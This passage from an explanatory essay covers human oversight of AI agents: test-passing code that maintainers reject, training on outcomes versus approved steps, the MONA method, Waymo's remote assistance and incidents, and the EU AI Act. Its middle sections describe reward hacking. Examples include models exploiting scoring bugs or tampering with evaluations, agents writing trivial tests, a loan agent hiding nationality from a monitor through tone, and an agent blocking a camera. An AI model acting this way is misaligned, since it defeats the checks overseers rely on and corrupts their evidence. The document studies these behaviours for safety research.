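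Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to solve the original problem. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the tests. The developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code were therefore relying on a weak one.

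METR cautions against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may well do better. An earlier METR comparison is even weaker evidence because it covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

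Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that project tests may be too strict because they were written for one particular change, so a different solution can fail. To check for this, METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. In this sample, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

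Acceptance looks somewhat better when people can work with the agent on a change. Microsoft reports that over ten months, its team merged 535 of 878 pull requests (61%) from a Copilot agent into the core code of .NET, its programming platform. This figure isn't directly comparable with METR's, because it isn't limited to changes that passed the tests, and an unmerged request may have been an experiment or still open. It does reflect real decisions by people who remained responsible for the code.

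### Why the old program made Bun a favourable case

The maintainers' objections to poor style would have mattered less in the Bun port, because the agents were copying the structure of a program the team already knew. Anyone who understood the Zig code could find their way around the Rust code. A new program's structure is unfamiliar, and its maintainers may not learn it until something breaks.

The old program also settled most questions about what the new one should do. An agent that was unsure how Bun should handle an unusual file could look at the Zig code. With new software, somebody has to make those decisions, and a preference that nobody wrote down can't appear in the tests. If the same agent writes the program and its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, and every test will pass.

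Bun's tests existed before the port, and the agents had to pass them without deleting or skipping any. Developers can also test a port by giving any input to both the old and new versions and comparing the outputs, without working out the right answer first.

Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used a stricter check on a smaller port. The developer had agents translate parts of a JavaScript engine into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and reported no regressions. Identical output is stronger evidence than passing a fixed set of tests, but this port was about one-fortieth the size of the Bun port, and the developer directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Much of what Bun does is also harder to compare, because it depends on timing, memory and network connections.

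Comparing a new program with the old one can't reveal a mistake that both share. The agents copied an error in Bun's file-name list that had gone unnoticed in the Zig version. It was discovered only because the block size of 64 made the program reach the faulty line, where the Rust version crashed.

Passing tests is therefore good evidence when the tests cover how people use the program, someone other than the agent has decided what the correct results are, and a faulty release can be withdrawn before it does lasting harm. A faithful port can meet the first two conditions much more easily than a new product can. Whether it meets the third depends on what the software controls.

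Even in a large program, people can read the parts that the tests and the compiler check least. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must ensure some of the memory safety that the compiler normally checks. At 300 lines an hour, one person could read them in 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. In a new product, it may be better to spend that time reading the tests, because agents will keep changing the code until it passes them, even if a test is wrong.

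## Training on results or on approved steps

An agent that keeps changing its code until the tests pass affects one program. If a developer also trains the model on whether its code passes, the model becomes more likely to write that kind of code for everyone who uses it. Judgement during training therefore has wider effects than a decision about one plan or result, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

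Developers do much of this training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. For example, a chatbot may learn to agree with users' mistakes because people rate agreement highly.

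Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final result is good, and process supervision on whether its individual steps are. They resemble result review and action approval, respectively, except that the judgement changes how the model behaves in future tasks.

### Marking the answer or marking the working

School mathematics suits a comparison of training on results and training on approved steps, because a program can check the answer and a person can check each line of the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school word problems. They measured how often the model's final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the working contained a mistake, which is the mathematical version of corrupt success.

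For outcome supervision, the researchers trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, regardless of the steps. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate worked solutions written by people. They also tried adding a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a judge's verdict. The main model generated 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers used the reward model's scores to choose the final answer when there was one, and otherwise took the most common answer.

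| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|
| On right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

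The two kinds of training led to similar answers, but the model trained on right answers made errors in its working far more often. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed this.

The percentages for faulty working are rough, because each comes from only 200 problems and the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both checkers had to find a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is too small to be meaningful.

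Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the reward model trained only on answers agreed more closely with people's marks on the steps than with the answer labels it had learned from. Perhaps this is because a wrong step in simple arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer. They caution that the effect may be specific to these problems.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder mathematics and far more human feedback. People working for OpenAI labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A reward model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and it scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities. One doubtful step could therefore lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

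The reward model then chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 problems. On a separate set of recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was unfair. Lightman and colleagues repeated it on a smaller scale with the same solutions for both models, using their large reward model in place of human labellers, and process supervision still performed better.

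However, they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training is a much harder test of a reward model, because it keeps pushing the model being trained towards whatever scores highly, including anything the reward model scores highly by mistake.

### Why developers turned to checkable answers

That pressure is one reason reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, now learn largely from results that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an influential example. The first version of the model, R1-Zero, earned rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

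For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training software compared each solution's reward r with the others:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

A positive A makes similar solutions more likely, and a negative A makes them less likely. Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format and four have the right answer. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each solution with the right answer gets A = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out also gets 1.73.

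Despite this blind spot, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged answers or steps, because it had found that long training leads to reward hacking. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company also said it abandoned step rewards because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is right. People can judge the steps, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls human labels expensive and hard to scale.

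DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. This is an argument for outcome supervision even if step labels were free.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned judge of steps brings back the weakness that checkable answers had removed, and replaces it with fixed program checks on each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can exploit quirks in a learned judge without reasoning any better. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a whole solution is right, and the model gets better at checking individual steps as a by-product. This fits Uesato and colleagues' surprising results, but the method only works where the steps determine the outcome, so a model would learn nothing from an identity check that makes no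 difference to the final booking.

Many tasks have no checkable answer. For these, DeepSeek still used reward models based on preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

A checkable result is also only as reliable as the check. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task set-up to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models disavowed such cheating, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures this behaviour in 13 leading models that use tools, with tasks that offer shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the evaluation functions.

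Asking a model not to reward hack doesn't reliably help. In one test, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 70% with that request added, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

When developers notice bad behaviour, they usually patch the reward so that it no longer reinforces that behaviour. But a trick is harder to notice when the model spreads it over several steps that each look harmless.

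### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking that nobody notices, in which the AI needs at least two steps to get the high reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step 1 that leads to the highest expected value of

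r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on until the task ends. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Since later rewards are part of the sum, training strengthens any early step that makes them larger. Such steps include useful preparation, but also steps that weaken a later check.

Rewarding steps that look good doesn't solve this problem if each step is still also credited with later rewards. The model then learns a process that looks good to the judge and also leads to a high final score, and that process may be a well-disguised trick. This is why Farquhar and colleagues consider process supervision insufficient.

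MONA trains each step separately. At step 1, it favours the action with the highest

r₁ + A₁

A₁ is the approval of an overseer, who must estimate how useful step 1 will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it led to. At step 2, training uses r₂ + A₂, and nothing from step 2 is used to train step 1.

"Myopic" refers to the training, which optimizes only one step ahead. The overseer provides the foresight, so the agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, provided each step seems worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it. A step that sets up a trick gets no extra reward, because the reward from the trick comes later and doesn't count towards that step.

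Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent's reward gives it an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

### A two-step example

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests, and the agent receives a reward for the program equal to the share of its own tests that the program passes. The numbers are invented, and γ is 1.

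| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: reward and approval for the tests | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Step 2: reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The trivial tests are correct but check almost nothing, so even a useless program passes them. Ordinary training compares the totals for both steps, 1.7 for trivial tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, and so teaches the agent to write trivial tests. The overseer preferred the thorough tests, but trivial tests gain 0.3 at step 2, which outweighs the 0.1 they lose at step 1.

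MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.7 at step 1, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. At step 2 it learns to write the best program it can for those tests and earns 0.7. Its total reward is lower than the ordinary agent's, but its program is better.

Let d be the overseer's preference for the honest step and g the later gain from the trick. Ordinary training teaches the trick whenever g is greater than d. MONA teaches it only if d is negative, that is, if the overseer prefers the wrong step. The overseer only has to rank the current step correctly, without discovering the trick or guessing how much it would gain. If they score both sets of tests equally, MONA gives the agent no reason to choose the trivial ones, although the agent could still choose them by chance.

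### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments designed to produce reward hacking. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards for the same steps and differed only in whether a later reward counted towards an earlier step.

**Writing tests, then code.** This experiment works much like the example above. A separate model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten tests that all used an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.

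The ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither had seen. A developer who looked only at the reward would have picked the agent that was worse at programming.

Two features of the design encouraged the trick. Longer programs lost points, which favoured returning the list unchanged. The instructions also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because without this statement it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

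An agent read an invented loan application, wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The training data were deliberately biased so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The sign of the applicant's cash flow (income minus expenses) matched the correct decision only 70% of the time.

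A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent did better than that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, the summary for the Welsh woman praised her low debt relative to her income, while the one for the English woman warned that she had very little money left over.

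To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

The monitor normally penalised the agent for mentioning nationality, but in one run Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of it. The agent still hid nationality. They think the original model already avoided mentioning nationality, and that this steered the agent towards a hidden method. If so, removing the penalty won't necessarily make an agent's reasoning honest.

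**Pushing boxes past a camera.** The third environment is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and earn a second reward of 1 point. Each move loses 0.01 points and the task lasts at most 50 moves, so the agent always gains more from the second box than it loses by making the extra moves.

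In the version with a neural network, the ordinary agent used the trick in 91.5% of cases and did the job as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never used the trick and did the job as intended in 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these percentages from the published data. An agent that had started out using the trick every time also stopped using it under MONA, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering a trick.

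Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead they trained the agent to look. The further ahead it looked, the more often it blocked the camera. But when they made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job at all. A developer with an unreliable overseer may therefore have to accept some risk of multi-step hacking to get a useful agent.

The experiments are good evidence that MONA's mechanism works, since they changed little besides the way rewards flow between steps. They are weaker evidence about today's agents, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, while a coding agent may take hundreds. The grid task had more steps, but its approval came from a calculation with the right way to do the job already built in.

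### What the overseer has to foresee

No such calculation exists for most real work, so a person would have to judge whether a step is a good idea before seeing where it leads, as someone approving a plan does. If they don't understand why a step is useful, they give it low approval and the agent learns to avoid it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. But when the reward is flawed, the overseer can't tell whether a strategy they don't understand is brilliant or is reward hacking.

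The agent isn't limited to what its overseer could do, since judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. In theory, if the approval measures how well an expert would do after each possible step, a MONA agent performs at least as well as the expert. With perfect foresight, it would find the best possible strategy.

Seeing more of a job's effects usually helps a person who is reviewing that job alone, but showing overseers the consequences to improve their foresight during training can bring the problem back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy's decisions responded to tone.

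Consulting a better forecaster carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why it works. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems good for reasons they understand, rather than whether it will score well.

MONA also can't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A chatbot could likewise flatter the user in a single reply. Developers can make each step short enough for the overseer to judge, but the overseer would then have to make more judgements, with hundreds per run for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

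MONA removes an incentive to cheat, but cheating can still occur. A model may have picked up the tendency elsewhere in its training, or an agent can stumble on the first step of a trick that also happens to look good. For these reasons, and because MONA would probably reduce performance, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of early 2025. They recommended better monitoring first and saw MONA as preparation for systems whose tricks people could no longer detect.

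But Farquhar and colleagues also warned about using a monitor's verdict as a reward. Suppose an agent in training learns to make money by emailing malicious software, and a scanner catches the software. If the developer penalises whatever the scanner finds, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. They compared this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. Similarly, automatic checks on a coding agent's commands may work well as a barrier but become less reliable if developers also reward the agent for getting past them.

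### Can a model do the approving?

If people can't judge hundreds of steps per run, a model could learn to do it for them. Heath tested this in the camera environment. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to the trick. Heath used the difference between these probabilities as the approval.

In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time and failed the rest of the time. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of reward hacking is weak evidence that the learned approval was safe.

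The test was also very small. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the trick back. Heath's result therefore doesn't count against MONA, but it does show that the original experiment's success depended heavily on perfect approval, which came from a calculation.

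A learned approver also has the problem that made DeepSeek give up learned reward models. The approver makes mistakes, and training will push the agent towards any step the approver wrongly accepts. MONA stops the agent from setting up those mistakes several steps in advance, but not from exploiting them directly.

### When tired approvals become training data

People can be poor approvers too. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about begins when a developer treats approvals from tired users as evidence of good work.

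The approval rates for Claude Code's prompts illustrate how weak the signal could become. Suppose an agent earned 1 point for every approved command, and people approved safe commands 97% of the time. If reviewers refused every dangerous command, safe commands would earn 0.97 points more on average than dangerous ones. If reviewers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the difference would be only about 0.11 points. A small bonus, such as one for finishing sooner, could then make the dangerous command earn more. This illustration combines figures from two different settings and doesn't assume that Anthropic trains its models this way.

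The signal could also weaken over time. If the model learns to write plans that are easy to skim, people look less closely, and their approvals become even less informative. Mitchell and colleagues write, "The human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." They point out that no developer has to want this. It is enough that the reward measures approval when the goal is carefully examined, correct work.

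There is solid evidence for some parts of this loop. In the experiments with permission prompts, people approved things they should have refused. Chatbots that flatter their users show that models learn to exploit weaknesses in human ratings. There is also a real case of one model's habits passing to the next. According to MIRI, OpenAI's models learned during training to mention creatures such as goblins, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, until several models kept mentioning creatures.

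The goblins show that a quirk can grow through repeated training, but tired users didn't cause that quirk. Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue can lead to careless approval, which can in turn produce a model that encourages more of both, but they haven't observed this complete loop. To look for it, they suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue.

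MONA wouldn't break the loop, because a careless approval is a mistake about a single step, and MONA relies on approval to judge where each step will lead. But approval for training doesn't have to come from a hurried user. Farquhar and colleagues point out that overseers can spend far longer on a step during training than they could while an agent waits. Before training on users' approvals, a developer could ask rested experts to re-examine a sample of them, and discard approvals from long sessions if the experts disagree with them too often.

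## Driverless cars: people advise and the car decides

People who judge an agent's steps during training can take as long as they need, but a car on a freeway keeps moving while someone thinks. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, leaves every driving decision to its software, and people at remote centres only advise it.

### How a car gets advice

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the software can't determine which lane they close. The software sends a question to a remote worker, who sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The worker can say which lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The software compares the proposal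 with what its sensors detect and can reject or delay it. In one case that Waymo filmed, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter (2026) that its remote workers wait in a pool until a car sends a request, and don't watch cars for signs of trouble. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo says the answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the worker's thinking time, and that in most cases the software settles the question before the answer arrives.

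About 70 workers are on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. In February 2026 they served about 3,000 cars, which together drove more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet therefore covered about 23,800 miles each hour. If moving cars averaged 20 mph, about 1,190 were moving at any moment, or 17 for each worker on duty.

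Waymo treats how often its cars request help as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose this figure. Waymo says that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to. The small staff doesn't prove that requests are rare, because 70 workers could answer 25,200 an hour if each request took ten seconds, slightly more than one for every mile driven.

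### Is giving advice a kind of driving?

A remote driver steers and brakes, while a remote assistant gives information to software that does the driving. The Blaze quotes Senate testimony in which Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the assistant's guidance is "just one additional input". Waymo reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its practices in 2025 and found that they matched the industry's definition of assistance.

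Tesla allows more remote driving than Waymo. Tesla told Markey in a letter that its remote operators can take direct control as a last resort and drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February the company had never used it outside training.

The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that providing "one additional input" can be enough to make someone a driver. An incident in Austin supports him. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The software sent a remote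 worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. There was no crash.

The software's right to reject advice didn't help. It can check a proposed path against its own view of the road, but it had requested help with the bus's signals, presumably because it couldn't interpret them reliably. It therefore had little basis for rejecting the answer. This reverses the usual roles in Aghion and Tirole's model. The car had formal authority but lacked the information, so the worker had real authority over whether it moved.

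Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence contributed. The worker was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff can't explain the mistake. Requiring a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus might be a better safeguard, since waiting does little harm and a wrong answer could kill a child.

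### Too fast for approval

At 65 mph, a car travels about 29 metres per second. The table shows how far it travels during various delays. The first two delays are Waymo's median times for sending a signal one way, and the others are assumptions.

| What happens | Time | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| A signal reaches a worker in the United States | 0.15 seconds | 4 metres |
| A signal reaches a worker abroad | 0.25 seconds | 7 metres |
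| An alert driver starts to brake | 1.5 seconds | 44 metres |
| A remote worker's answer arrives quickly | 5 seconds | 145 metres |
| A remote worker's answer arrives slowly | 10 seconds | 291 metres |

Now suppose the car detects a stopped truck 100 metres ahead. If it brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it needs

29² / (2 × 7) ≈ 60 metres

to stop. It therefore has to start braking within 40 metres, or 1.4 seconds. Sending a request to an American centre and getting an answer back takes 0.3 seconds, which leaves 1.1 seconds for the worker to look at the video, understand it and approve the braking. The worker would also have 16 other moving cars to deal with. If each car asked for approval only once a second, that would be 17 prompts a second.

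The time a person needs to understand the scene matters far more than the delay in signals from abroad that worries Markey's office. Bringing all the workers to the United States would save only about 0.2 seconds per exchange, or 6 metres of travel.

A human supervisor in the driver's seat would have no transmission delay but could still stop paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, studies this problem in cars that automate only part of the driving. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the monotony of supervising such cars can cause attention fatigue, and many drivers trust the technology too much.

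### The safety record

The crash record is the best evidence for leaving moment-to-moment decisions to the machine. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance.

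Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal regulator. For human drivers, it uses police reports from the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be lower, by 74%.

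IIHS independently found a similar reduction. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police. The second figure is based on only 64 crashes, and the researchers had to judge which ones a person would have reported. It also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

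The comparison may still overstate the cars' safety advantage. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or tired, so the record doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

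The cars and the remote staff both contributed to the safety record. But the staff probably did little to prevent collisions, since their answers take seconds and Waymo doesn't design requests for that purpose. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the remote worker became involved afterwards. According to the NTSB, the worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

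A low crash rate can also hide dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. When the car in Austin passed the school bus, it added to Waymo's mileage without adding a crash, much as a customer-service agent can get full marks after breaking a rule. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure can't show that the cars are safer than people there.

### Into closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said there was no collision or injury on Route 101.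 It also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, lists six occasions in April when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. By 29 June the company had updated the software on all its driverless cars. It also enabled remote staff to do more once a car was inside a construction zone.

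The DMV and Waymo don't mention remote staff in their public statements about the November incidents, so it is unclear whether the cars requested help. If the software didn't recognise the closure, nothing would have prompted a request, and nobody was watching the road for the car. If the software detected the cones but rated another hazard as worse, the car may have driven between them without requesting help.

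People can notice what the software misses. A passenger whose car drove through a construction zone in May told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Remote staff could have seen much of this through the car's cameras, but they normally look only after the software contacts them.

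They might also have had time to help. If a closure is visible from 500 metres away, a car at 65 mph takes 17 seconds to reach it, which is longer than Waymo says an answer usually takes. A person can't approve every use of the brakes, but could approve a decision to drive between cones. For this to work, the car would have to slow down and request approval whenever its software detected cones across its path, however confident the software was.

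Remote staff could also protect the cars that follow. If the three cars reached the closure a few minutes apart, an alert from the first would have given someone time to close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet. Waymo can do this for planned roadworks before any car arrives. It had changed its procedures for planned closures by early July, but the cars still entered the planned closure in November.

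On Interstate 280, Highway Patrol officers noticed the problem themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers, and that the Highway Patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident. The officers met one requirement for a working stop, notice of the problem, but apparently lacked another, a channel to the company. Stopping a car can be slow even with such a channel. At a shooting scene in Austin, an officer in contact with Waymo needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

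### Who can keep the cars off the road

People have much more authority over where and when the cars drive than over how they drive. California's DMV decides which parts of the state they may use, and CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that it approved a much larger area in November 2025. Waymo can set its own limits within the permitted area. In April 2026 it tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather, according to NHTSA. The tighter restrictions were evidently not enough everywhere, because in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets.

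The state gained more precise powers in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. Police can cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When local officials close an area in an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Some provisions take effect later than others. At 65 mph, a car covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds and 3.5 kilometres in two minutes, so these powers can keep cars away from a fire but can't prevent a collision seconds away.

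Withdrawing the cars takes even longer. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered closed lanes in May, and the DMV imposed its ban six days after the November closure. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It comes too late for cars already in a closed lane, but whatever the software would have decided, it can stop the whole fleet from repeating the mistake.

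Someone then has to decide when the cars can return. After the May incidents, Waymo reviewed its own fix and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Just over four months later, its cars were in another closure. This time Waymo has to convince the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The crash record can't settle that question, because the seven entries in May and the three in November don't appear in it as crashes. A better test is how often the cars handle a closure correctly. Cars that wrongly enter one closure in 100 would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent closures without a mistake. Waymo can collect this evidence without driverless cars, since it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It would have to count a failure each time a specialist kept the car out of a closure.

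## What European law requires of the person who decides

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out what the people who oversee certain AI systems must be able to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts important decisions about people that involve no human judgement.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act's oversight rule, Article 14, covers only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated by certain other EU laws, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its maker intends it for a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as employment, law enforcement and essential services (including credit). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.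 Agents that book trips or write code will usually fall outside Article 14.

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the deployer's overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor its operation for anomalies;
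- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there are signs that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The stop requirement would rule out a system like the email agent that ignored Summer Yue's messages, if such an agent were high-risk. Halting in a "safe state" matters too, because an agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other.

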